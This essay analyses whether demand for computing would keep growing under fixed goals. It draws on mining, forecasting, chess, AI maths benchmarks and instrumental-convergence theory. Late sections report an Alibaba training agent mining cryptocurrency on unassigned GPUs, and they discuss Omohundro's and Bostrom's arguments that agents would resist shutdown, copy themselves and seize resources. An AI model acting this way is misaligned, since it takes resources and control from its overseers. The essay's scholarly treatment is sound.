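If people's wants stopped changing tomorrow while computing kept getting cheaper, which parts of today's demand would keep growing? The answer depends on whether we hold fixed people's wants for particular products or the more general wants behind them. A British household of 1800 had no wish for electric light, but its members may well have wanted to read after dark. Witt (2017) describes a related difficulty in judging whether consumption growth makes people better off, which is that if preferences change, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. Nobody seems to have measured computing by the kind of want it serves, so what follows is a rough sorting.

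Entertainment takes a large part of total computing, as the share of game consoles in 2007 suggests. If tastes stayed fixed, the computing demanded for each hour of play or viewing would grow until the pictures were as realistic as people can perceive. A taste for novelty would not change this much, because making someone a new film every evening would take a steady amount of computing once films were as good as they could get. The number of people and their waking hours limit communication in a similar way.

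Firms that use computing to serve customers would keep buying it for some time, because they could still replace staff with machines. After that, their use of computing would depend on how much their customers bought. Advertising is an exception, because each firm advertises partly to take customers from its competitors.

Demand for computing in science and medicine depends least on people acquiring new wants. People wanted to know tomorrow's weather and to live longer before computers existed, and neither want is close to satisfied. This demand would continue as long as more arithmetic gave better answers. It is also the part of human demand most like that of an agent pursuing one fixed goal. Historically it has been small, judging by supercomputers' tiny share of computing capacity in 2007, though scientists also use other machines.

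Rivalry between buyers could absorb any amount of computing without a single new want. Bitcoin is the purest case. The network pays out a reward about every ten minutes, and a miner's chance of winning it equals that miner's share of all the guesses that miners' computers make. Suppose n equal miners compete for rewards worth R a day, and each guess costs p. A miner who makes x of the X guesses gains R·x/X − p·x. Each miner adds guesses until one more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when

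p · X = R · (1 − 1/n).

With many miners, total spending is close to R whatever a guess costs. If chips become a hundred times better, miners make a hundred times as many guesses without earning any more bitcoin, so ε is 1 and the number of operations never saturates. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated in 2025 that mining used about 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, a third of the International Energy Agency's figure for data centres.

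Trading works similarly. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), studied brief price gaps between a share fund traded in New York and the matching futures contract in Chicago. As traders bought faster equipment, the typical gap went from lasting 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. The profit available from each gap hardly changed, so traders still had a reason to pay to be first.

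These are a commercial form of Keynes's relative needs, and they apply to machines more easily than the taste for games does. Whatever its goal, an AI that had to compete with others for something scarce could have the same reason to keep adding computing, but it would not have that reason without rivals.

If human wants stopped changing, most present use of computing would probably continue, and growth would come from automation, research and rivalry. New kinds of entertainment and consumer services, which have been a large part of the history of computing, would stop appearing.

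### Human attention

Wiesner and colleagues saw human attention as one of the limits on earlier kinds of computing. Somebody has to look at every film, message and search result, so people's waking hours limit how much of this output they can use, but not how much computing goes into each hour of it.

A person who read language model output at 240 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 230,000 words, or some 300,000 tokens. If everyone alive did this, they would read about 2.5 quadrillion tokens a day. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, which is less than 2 per cent of what everyone could read in that time. The world was nowhere near this ceiling, although the practical limit is far lower because nobody spends the whole day reading what a chatbot writes.

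Software agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, already process more text for some individuals than those people could read. Uber's cap of $1,500 a month per employee would buy about 2.2 billion tokens at the average price businesses paid in September 2026, more than 200 times what the employee could read. Much of this text is code and instructions that the model processes again at every step, and no person needs to see it.

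Agents therefore remove the limit set by how much people can read. Somebody still has to choose the task, judge the result and want it enough to pay, and these steps may become the new bottlenecks. A firm that can produce a thousand reports a day has no use for most of them if its managers act on only two. An agent that keeps a warehouse stocked or tests software can work without any reader, but demand for its work still comes from the people who buy the goods or use the software. These limits apply less to agents that bargain or compete with other agents, since each side gains by computing a little longer than the other.

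If companies' agents come to use most of the world's computing, sales will show how much computing it takes to serve human wants by machine, but not what an agent would want if it were buying for itself.

### Noah Smith's argument

The economics writer Noah Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, used the history of human consumption to argue that a very capable AI need not be insatiable. Economists usually assume that for any set of purchases, there is a slightly different set that the consumer would prefer. This assumption, called local nonsatiation, fails for a consumer with a bliss point, meaning a situation that could not be improved. In the passage that Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* reproduces, Smith argues that an AI able to rewrite its own utility function could give itself a bliss point and would then have no use for unlimited water, energy or land.

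He thinks people are already moving in this direction, even though they can't rewrite their desires. As societies get richer, their consumption of goods levels off, they buy more services, and they put less strain on the Earth's resources. He suggests giving a fairly smart AI the ability to change its utility function, so that it could turn itself into a "harmless stoner". As a backup, he would also develop space, where machines could find resources without competing with people.

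The claim about goods is partly true. Services now make up about two thirds of American consumer spending, up from well under half in 1950. But American spending on goods has kept rising after inflation, and some of the apparent saving in materials came from rich countries moving their factories abroad. Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues, in *The material footprint of nations* (2015), included the raw materials used to make imports and found that a country's use of materials rose by about 6 per cent for every 10 per cent rise in GDP.

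As people shift their spending from goods to services, they may buy fewer objects but much more computation. A household that replaces DVDs with a streaming subscription now depends on a data centre. Online services have also replaced many paper maps, photo albums and bank branches. Smith could answer that a terawatt-hour for streaming is still a smaller burden than the factories and lorries it replaced, and he may well be right. His example would then show people using less of some resources and more of others, including computing.

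Smith's human example also works by a different mechanism from the one he proposes for AI. Rich people buy fewer extra goods because they already have most of the goods they want. They have not edited their wants to make them easier to satisfy, and most people decline when drugs or meditation offer something close to that. An AI deciding whether to rewrite its utility function would presumably judge the change by its current utility function. If it wanted as many paintings as possible, it would expect to make fewer if it became content with what it had, and would have a reason to refuse. Smith's proposal has a better chance if the AI wants a feeling of satisfaction, because the rewrite would give it that feeling.

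## When the goal stays fixed, does more computing keep paying?

An AI that wanted only to make as many paintings as possible would keep one goal for as long as it ran. Most people who buy computing have many goals and keep adding new ones, but a few users' goals have changed less. Weather services have tried to reduce the same forecast errors since the 1950s, and chess programmers have tried to write stronger programs for about as long. Their records show how the marginal value of computing, which is how much one more unit helps achieve a goal, changes when the goal stays the same.

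### Steady gains from exponential growth

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field they fitted a straight line between performance P and the logarithm of computing C:

P = a + b · log₁₀ C

The number b is the gain from a tenfold increase in computing. This gain is the same whether computing goes from one unit to ten or from a million to ten million, so steady progress requires exponential growth in computing.

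| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation the line accounts for | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | Error in temperature three days ahead | 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match to the real shape, out of 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory wells that find oil | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

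The average error in three-day temperature forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while the agency's computing power grew by about 51 per cent a year. At the fitted rate, reducing the error by another degree would take about a thousand times as much computing, or 17 more years of growth at that pace.

This takes a lot of computing because a forecasting program divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how the air in each box affects its neighbours. Making the boxes half as long in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a global model with boxes one kilometre across, a common ambition, would take 2,000 times as much. Forecasters also run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how uncertain the forecast is. This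 set of forecasts, called an ensemble, can multiply the computing by another 50 to 100.

Chess programs have a similar problem because they look ahead through possible moves. If each player had ten possible moves per turn, a program looking four moves ahead (counting both players' moves) would have 10,000 positions to consider, and one looking six moves ahead would have a million. Between 1957 and 2019, chess programs improved by about 38 Elo points a year, while the computing they used grew by 38 per cent a year.

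These records span decades, and anything else that improved over that time could explain part of the fit. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers know from experiments that computing improves results. NOAA, for example, can let a calculation that has to finish in one hour run for two, to see what a machine twice as fast would achieve. This is good evidence that computing helps, but weaker evidence of how much. Programmers were also improving their methods as computing grew, and a regression on computing alone counts gains from those methods as gains from computing.

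In chess, the line relating computing to playing strength leaves only 12 per cent of the variation in strength unexplained. Yet Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that a modern program running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played as well as Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov a few years later, was a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. Better programs must therefore account for a large part of the improvement that seems to come from more computing.

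The evidence from the other fields is thinner. The protein line is based on five programs, though they cover a 100,000-fold range of computing. Thompson and colleagues wanted to study four oil companies, but three had too little data or data they didn't trust, which left only BP. BP's chance of finding oil with a given amount of computing fell by about 14 percentage points a year, because companies drill the easier places first. On these figures, BP would have needed ten times as much computing every three years to keep its success rate constant. The estimate is too rough to rely on, but it illustrates how a fixed goal can require more and more computing as the easy ways of achieving it run out.

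A straight line cannot hold for ever either. NOAA's would reach zero error after about nine more tenfold increases in computing, and error cannot be negative. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing reduces the three-day error by about 8 per cent of its current value. That curve never reaches zero, and it fits the past almost as well. Meteorologists generally believe that small errors in the starting conditions make day-to-day forecasts useless beyond about two weeks, however powerful the computer. Three-day forecasts are well short of that limit.

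### Strength at chess, or beating the champion

How quickly returns diminish depends on how we measure the goal. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so every 400 points of advantage multiply a player's expected odds by ten. The gain of 242 points from ten times the computing therefore multiplies the odds by about four. The odds grow roughly as the 0.6 power of computing, so their returns diminish far more slowly than they would under logarithmic growth.

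A programmer who only wanted to beat one champion would care about the probability of winning. Ignoring draws, a program as strong as the champion wins 50 per cent of games. It would win about 80 per cent with ten times as much computing, 94 per cent with a hundred times as much and 98.5 per cent with a thousand times as much. Any further computing could add only about 1.5 percentage points.

Spending on computer chess followed this second pattern. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the cost of the hardware peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell. IBM retired Deep Blue after it won. Programs kept getting stronger on cheaper computers, and by 2021 the best of them, Stockfish, was rated 665 points above the highest rating any person has reached. In Go the cost peaked in 2008, when programmers ran a new search method on supercomputers, and again in 2016, when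 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history. The people paying for these machines wanted to beat a human champion, and once they had, they saw little reason to pay for larger machines.

### Weather forecasting since 2025

Weather forecasters have recently found a method that needs much less computing to produce a forecast. They train a neural network on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, then feed each prediction back in to get the next, instead of calculating the physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running an ensemble of 51 such forecasts on 1 July 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that the ensemble was more than ten times as fast as the physics-based system, used about a thousandth of the energy, and was up to 20 per cent more accurate on measures including surface temperature.

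Part of the reduction in computing comes from the new ensemble's coarser grid. Its points are 31 kilometres apart, compared with 9 kilometres for the physics-based one, so it covers the globe with about a twelfth as many points. But most of the reduction comes from using a trained network instead of a physics-based model. NOAA has made a similar change. *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* (Jacobs) reports that a 16-day forecast from the new system takes 0.3 per cent of the computing NOAA's standard model needs, not counting the computing used to train the network.

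ECMWF (2026) told its users that the gain in skill was similar to that from ten years of research and development. NOAA's computing grew about sixtyfold per decade in the record that Thompson and colleagues studied. So a better method, using much less computing per forecast, achieved an improvement that would otherwise have taken years of larger machines. The fitted line, which described one way of forecasting, overstated how much computing the goal required.

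The saving would have been enough to run much larger ensembles. Fifty forecasts are enough to estimate the likely range of tomorrow's temperature, but an extreme storm might appear in only one of them or in none. In an early test on a coarse grid, ECMWF needed about two and a half minutes on one GPU for a 15-day forecast. At that speed, 42 GPUs could produce a thousand forecasts in an hour. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* mentions the potential for "much larger and/or more frequent ensembles".

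ECMWF has not yet used that potential. When it upgraded the system in May 2026, it kept the 51 forecasts, the 31-kilometre grid and the four runs a day, and added forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover and one more level in the upper atmosphere. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* still described large, rapidly generated ensembles as a possibility the technology opened up. ECMWF had used some of the computing it saved for a finer grid before the system entered service, since its first experimental ensembles ran on a grid of about 111 kilometres and it planned to reduce the spacing next.

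ECMWF still runs its physics-based forecasts every day alongside the new ones, so its total computing has not fallen. The new ensemble adds about 0.1% to the energy the old one uses, plus the energy for training. ECMWF keeps the physics-based system because no other system provides all the forecast products its users need in enough detail. The neural network also needs an accurate picture of the atmosphere to start from, which ECMWF makes by combining observations with the physics-based model. Its researchers would like to calculate that picture in finer detail, which they describe as "extremely computationally demanding".

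ECMWF also plans to buy more computing. Its *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility (HPCF)* (2025) asked suppliers for a machine with four equal sections for physics-based simulation and three GPU sections for machine learning, one of them mainly for large-scale training. ECMWF's *Computing power is the backbone for sustaining world-leading weather forecasts* calls investment in computing essential and says it would make larger ensembles possible, among other things. The latter was an appeal to the governments that would have to pay, so it is better evidence of what ECMWF would like than of what the extra computing is worth.

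The forecasters' goal did not change, and they did not want a smaller computer even after a method cut the energy per forecast a thousandfold. But the method has been in service for only a short time, and they have not rushed to use the freed capacity for more forecasts of the same kind.

### Goals that computing finished

Some users with a fixed goal reached it, most clearly in checkers. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues, proved that the game ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. They had worked on the proof with interruptions since 1989, often using dozens of computers at once. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but the proof needed only a small fraction of them, because a player who knows the right replies never reaches the others. If the goal is not to lose, more computing now adds nothing, because a program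 that follows the proof can't lose from the opening position.

Chess is also a finite game, so the marginal value of computing for playing it must eventually reach zero. But it has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions by the usual estimates, so nobody expects a computer to work through them all.

Payroll stopped benefiting from faster computers almost at once. The computer at J. Lyons, the tea-shop chain, could calculate one employee's pay in about a second and a half, a job that took an experienced clerk about eight minutes. Once the pay is right to the penny, a faster machine can't make it more correct. It can only finish sooner, which doesn't help if the payroll is already done on time.

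More computing would do little to improve tide tables. The Moon and the Sun cause the tides and move regularly, so a sum of waves with known periods can predict the height of the sea at a port. From 1910 to 1965 the US government did this with a brass machine of gears and pulleys that added up 37 waves, and NOAA still uses 37 as its standard number. An hourly table for one port for a year takes about 324,000 cosines, which a phone can calculate in well under a second. The remaining errors come mostly from wind and air pressure, and adding more waves would not remove them.

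Predicting how high the water will actually be during a storm therefore requires a weather forecast, which can use almost unlimited computing. The limit applied only to adding up regular waves. Whether a user with a fixed goal ever has enough computing can thus depend on how precisely the goal is described. Publishing the predicted tide needs no more computing, but more could still help someone who wants to know the height of the sea.

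### Who set the budgets

Other people decided how much computing each of these users could have, so none of them was an agent buying it for itself. Governments fund weather services because farmers, power companies and people in the path of a hurricane benefit from the forecasts. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year in the United States, and report that NOAA's tests of longer calculations are part of how it gets money for new computers. They also cite an estimate that an offshore well costs about $650 million, so oil companies can justify very large computers because avoiding one dry well may pay for the machine. IBM wanted to beat Kasparov partly for the publicity.

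The growth of computing in these fields therefore reflects both the technical return and the wealth and number of customers. NOAA might have bought more powerful computers even if the return on computing had fallen, because a richer country had more property for storms to destroy. The fitted number b measures how much a given amount of computing achieves, so it could also apply to a machine with the same goal and similar methods. The amount people spent doesn't apply to such a machine, because it depends on what the results were worth to them.

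Thompson and colleagues picked five fields in which people had kept adding computing for decades. They could hardly have measured a long-run return in a field like payroll, where people hadn't kept adding it. Their results show that returns to a fixed goal can continue as computing grows by many orders of magnitude, but not how common such goals are.

### AI systems on unsolved problems

AI systems allow a more direct test, because people can give them a fixed problem and a budget and record how they use it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes one of the clearest tests, which uses 68 problems posed or studied by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom chose them for their difficulty and interest from the 652 then unsolved on Bloom's website. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every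 step of a proof. It has one attempt at each problem and may spend up to $300 on computing and work for up to 72 hours.

Epoch AI, which runs the test, tried five models in its first round. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models solved none. Every failed attempt continued until the budget ran out.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes less systematic attempts with Astra, in which the researchers raised the budget per attempt and varied the set-up. Counting these, Astra solved five problems at least once.

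| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, roughly eleven times the official run's cost of about $20,000, and raised the number of solved problems from two to five. We shouldn't fit a line through these two results, because Epoch changed several things at once and tried some problems more often than others.

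How the spending was distributed is more informative. Astra solved two problems every time for less than $300, and three more needed luck or a little extra money. All the successes together cost only a few thousand dollars, so most of the money must have gone on the other 63 problems. Epoch made 172 attempts at those and solved none, so they seem to have been out of reach at any budget it tried. The returns came in steps, with long stretches where more computing brought no gain. An agent that cared only about one of the 63 unsolved problems would have gained nothing measurable from the extra money, though it could not have known that in advance.

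Later results again show how much depends on the method. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The list doesn't include what these solutions cost, so we can't tell how much of OpenAI's success came from a better model and how much from spending more. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, written before Astra's release, the blogger thezvi quoted OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to solve ten open problems would have cost about $2,000 in total.

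That is far less per solution than Epoch spent, but OpenAI's figure is for problems its model solved, while most of Epoch's money went on problems that Astra did not solve. Epoch also required each attempt to produce a Lean proof, which can be far longer than an ordinary one. An earlier 18-page AI proof took 1.2 million lines when people translated it into Lean, mainly because they had to derive a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain. So some of the computing in Epoch's test went into checking mathematics that the model might already have discovered.

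### When longer reasoning makes things worse

More computing can also lower performance, because a real system may not make the best use of what it has. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) measured how the accuracy of reasoning models changed when they reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic tests, and the paper then tested five kinds of task designed to find out when it would. One kind adds irrelevant numbers to a very simple question, such as how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has. On these questions, some models became less accurate the longer they reasoned, apparently because they found ways to use the numbers.

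The study counted accuracy as rising or falling only if it changed by more than 2 per cent and the confidence intervals didn't overlap, so the declines are unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers designed the tasks to produce declines. The results show that extra reasoning can make a model less accurate, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

Training can change how accuracy varies with the length of reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that answer questions about sound. The untrained model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning got longer, and a model with a standard kind of training gained no clear benefit. When training rewarded good reasoning steps as well as correct answers, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5 per cent. When training also penalised excessive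 reasoning, accuracy peaked at 77.1 per cent with only about 35 to 40 tokens. The difference between the two peaks is small, but the best amount of computing was modest and depended on the model's training.

### Agents that don't use their budgets

A system can also stop early even when more computing would help. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, had language models answer difficult questions by searching the web. They limited how many searches an agent could make and how many web pages it could open, and tested three limits with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

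| Limit for each tool | Searches made | Pages opened | Cost per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents | 12.6% |

With a limit of 100 searches, the agent made only about 14. It usually stopped because it judged its answer good enough or got stuck. The cost per question almost doubled between the lowest and highest limits, but accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Some of that gain may be noise, since most of it came between limits of 30 and 100, where the number of searches hardly changed.

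Liu and colleagues then added a message after each search, telling the agent how much of its budget it had used and how much was left, and asking it to make the best use of the rest. With this message and a limit of 10, the agent answered 12.8 per cent of the questions correctly, at 6.8 cents each. This was about as accurate as the ordinary agent with a limit of 100, at two thirds of the cost. With the message and a limit of 100, accuracy rose to 14.6 per cent. The agent could have benefited from more searches before, but it did so only when it was told it had them.

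Telling an agent to keep going also helps only up to a point. In another experiment, whenever the agent proposed an answer, the researchers told it that it had searches left and should explore further. They stopped when it had refused to search five times in a row. The ordinary agent improved for a while and then levelled off, while the agent that could see its budget kept improving for longer.

### The systems or the people running them

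Astra used its whole budget on every problem it failed to solve in Epoch's official run, while Gemini used about a seventh of its allowed searches in a test by Liu and colleagues. This difference doesn't show that Astra wants more computing, because the tests had different stopping rules. Epoch's software is designed to keep the agent working until it has a verified proof or reaches a limit, whereas Liu and colleagues let their agent stop at any time. The models were also released at different times, and a newer one might well persist for longer if left alone, but these results can't show whether it would.

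Training also reflects what people want. If developers reward a model for solving a problem and don't penalise it for computing, it will tend to learn to use whatever computing helps. If they penalise long reasoning, as in the audio study, it will learn to use less. In both cases the model's use of computing follows from the penalty its developers chose, which may be zero.

The strongest evidence that AI systems themselves want more computing would be an agent taking computing that nobody had assigned to it. Alibaba researchers have reported that an agent in training used some of their GPUs to mine cryptocurrency without being asked, but a single incident doesn't show that capable agents generally want more computing.

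Most of what we know about AI systems and computing therefore concerns how well they use an amount that people gave them. To measure how much computing an agent wants, researchers would have to give it a fixed goal and some money, and let it choose between buying more computing and paying for other ways of achieving the goal. Neither Epoch nor Liu and colleagues offered their agents that choice.

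## How much computing would an agent with a fixed goal want?

No experiment has tested how much computing an AI agent would choose, so most claims about it come from theory. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for nearly twenty years that an agent with almost any goal would want a great deal of computing.

### Chess robots and paperclips

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot, unless designed very carefully, would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called these tendencies drives and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he listed space, time, free energy and matter as the resources that help with almost every goal.

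The chess robot needs computing to choose its moves. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that it would also benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so even this goal gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Against any one opponent, extra computing soon adds almost nothing to the chance of winning, as we saw with Deep Blue. But the robot wants to win as many games as possible against good players. Once it wins nearly every game, it can win more by building copies of itself to play at other boards, and its demand for computing then depends on how many good opponents it can find.

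Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) lists cognitive enhancement and resource acquisition as convergent means, with qualifications. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own, and acquiring and running intelligence takes resources. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain once it finds a rock to live on. Bostrom expected an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly in the special case where its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence.

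People gather far more than they need, and Bostrom thought that much of this was about status, mates and influence. He argued that a superintelligence with no social rivals would still have reason to want more computing than it needs to run its own mind, because with mature technology it could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, including faster thinking, backup systems and defences. His case therefore doesn't rest on the human record, much of which he seems to attribute to a different cause.

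In the mathematical version of the example, a machine tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that such a machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Bostrom uses a similar agent in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions whether resources belong on the list. He imagined an agent with randomly selected desires and used decision theory to work out what it would tend to choose. He concluded that we should not give better than even odds to its choosing to enhance its own cognition or acquire resources. But he did find a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, and extra computing often does that. His result may depend more on which options he put in the models than on anything about computing.

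### Turning the Earth into a computer

*Prediction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and claims that any AI people can't control will turn the Earth into a giant computer, whatever its goal. Its example is an AI that wants as many "squiggles", or worthless shapes, as possible. The essay argues that such an AI would be making a mistake if it simply filled the Earth with squiggles, as people usually imagine. It could aim for nearly all the matter it can reach, and would do that better if it first became more intelligent and invented better technology. It could also never be certain that no rival superintelligence existed somewhere, so it would always have a reason to become more intelligent, and might make no squiggles for millions or even billions of years.

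One reader objected that a solid sphere is the worst shape for getting rid of heat, so computers in orbit around the Sun would work better. The author replied that the essay referred only to the Earth's surface. Another reader argued that intelligence has limited uses, since even the cleverest chess player loses with a large enough handicap, and expected the AI to build a giant factory instead. The author answered that more computing always helps with some tasks, such as calculating pi or predicting the future.

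Even if that is right, the argument has a gap. If some doubt always remains, more computing always has some value, but the AI must still compare that value with what it gives up to get the computing. Calculation also can't remove every doubt. To find out whether there is a rival in a distant galaxy, the AI would have to look with telescopes or probes, though computing might help it interpret what it saw and prepare for the worst.

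### Three demand curves

Suppose that c units of computing add V(c) to the achievement of the agent's goal. Each unit has a price p, which is how much the same energy and materials would have added if the agent had used them in some other way. The agent picks c to maximise

V(c) − p · c.

The agent should keep adding computing as long as one more unit adds more than p to V(c), and stop where V′(c) = p. Omohundro calls this the resource balance principle and applies it to everything an agent can divide among its parts, from memory to the effort it spends on mathematical theorems.

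How the agent responds to a lower price depends on the shape of V. Three simple shapes give three quite different answers.

- If V = ln c, then 1/c = p, so c = 1/p. The total given up, p · c, is always 1.
- If V = 2√c, then 1/√c = p, so c = 1/p². The total given up is 1/p, which rises as the price falls.
- If V = 1 − e^(−c), then e^(−c) = p, so c = ln(1/p). The total given up is p · ln(1/p), which shrinks to nothing as p approaches zero.

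Here is what each agent does when the price falls a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001.

| Value of computing | Computing at p = 0.1 | Computing at p = 0.001 | Given up at p = 0.1 | Given up at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln c | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2√c | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 − e^(−c) | 2.3 | 6.9 | 0.23 | 0.007 |

The logarithmic agent is Quiggin's weather forecaster again, with an elasticity ε of exactly 1. The square-root agent has an ε of 2. I call the agent in the bottom row bounded because it cannot achieve more than 100 per cent of its goal. It achieves 90 per cent of what is possible at the higher price and 99.9 per cent at the lower price, where more computing would help it little.

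The same chess computer can produce all three kinds of demand for computing, depending on whether its programmer cares about its Elo rating, its odds of winning, or beating one champion.

Growth in operations can't distinguish between these agents, and growth in spending helps only a little more. The bounded agent's ε is 1/c, which is above 1 while it has less than one unit of computing and below 1 afterwards. At first its demand looks insatiable, like British households' demand for light in the nineteenth century.

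Adding many buyers together makes it even harder to infer a single agent's demand from human demand. Suppose that each use of computing takes one unit and is then finished for good, and that the number of uses worth more than p is 1/p². Total demand at price p is then 1/p², the same as the square-root agent's, though each use is satiable. We therefore can't tell from sales figures whether an elastic market consists of insatiable wants or many satiable ones, and a machine with one goal might have just one satiable want.

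### What better decisions are worth

Much of the computing in these arguments serves to make better decisions, and there is a limit to what a better decision can be worth. Ronald Howard, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), measured the value of information by how much it improves the expected result of a choice. If U(a, s) is the result of action a when the facts are s, then knowing the facts for certain before choosing is worth

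E[max over a of U(a, s)] − max over a of E[U(a, s)],

where E is the average over what the agent thinks the facts might be. This is the value of perfect information. Suppose that exactly one of two plans will work, and the agent is 90 per cent sure that it is the first. If it chooses now, it succeeds with probability 0.9. If it knew the answer, it would succeed for certain, so even unlimited research is worth no more than 0.1.

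The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free information never lowers an agent's expected result if the agent uses it properly. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald extended the idea to computing in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated each computation as an action, which is worth taking if it is likely to improve the agent's next choice by enough to justify the time it takes, so a computation that could not change any choice is worth nothing.

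Bostrom mentions the first two points in a footnote, but his best-known example in the paper fits the limit. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips, and has made them, could still use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Suppose it thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that it has made a mistake, and that each test catches nine out of ten remaining mistakes, which it then corrects. All the tests it could run are together worth at most one thousandth of its goal, and the first provides 90 per cent of that, so the value of further tests follows the bounded agent's curve.

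The limit can still be very high. An agent that wants to fill the reachable universe with squiggles might give up whole galaxies for perfect information about which plan is best. The formula also covers only the actions the agent has already thought of, and a long calculation may turn up a new one. And it assumes that more thinking never leads to a worse choice, but some reasoning models have given worse answers when they thought for longer.

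The limit disappears when computing is itself the goal rather than a means of making decisions. For an agent that wants decimals of pi, V grows roughly in proportion to c. If each unit of computing adds v to the goal, the agent uses all it can get when p is below v, and none when p is above v. The same is true of an agent that wants as many simulated lives as possible. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, Omohundro expected efficient systems to replace physical events with simulations where they could, so some goals that look physical might be partly goals for computing.

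### When computing costs almost nothing

The human record shows demand at the prices people faced. Money not spent on computing can go to rent or holidays, so p never falls to zero, however cheap the machines become. Even when running personal computers harder would have cost only some electricity, they sat idle most of the time because their owners had other things to do than think of uses for them.

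A machine with a single goal may have no competing uses for its resources. Once Bostrom's agent has its 32 paperclips, it has no other use for a spare planet, so p is close to zero and a tiny gain could justify turning the planet into testing equipment. Its demand is this large even though its goal is about as limited as a goal can be. No history of sales could settle this step in the argument, because no human buyer has been in that position.

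How close to zero p must be varies greatly between agents. With 10^30 units of computing available, the logarithmic agent uses all of them if p is below 10^−30, and the square-root agent if p is below 10^−15. The bounded agent uses all of them only if p is below e^(−10^30), a decimal with about 4 × 10^29 zeros after the point. With p at 10^−100, it stops at 230 units. Other bounded goals approach their limit more slowly. If V = 1 − 1/(1+c), for example, the agent uses everything once p is below about 10^−60. But for any bounded goal, a small overlooked cost could change the answer.

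For Bostrom's agent, the drawback of another test might be the risk of doing harm. A robot arm could knock a paperclip into the furnace, or a new testing centre could attract an enemy. If each test has a one in a trillion chance of ruining the goal, then in the example above the agent runs nine tests and stops, because the tenth would gain slightly less than that. Bostrom says his conclusion holds only if the agent faces no relevant drawback and has no better action available.

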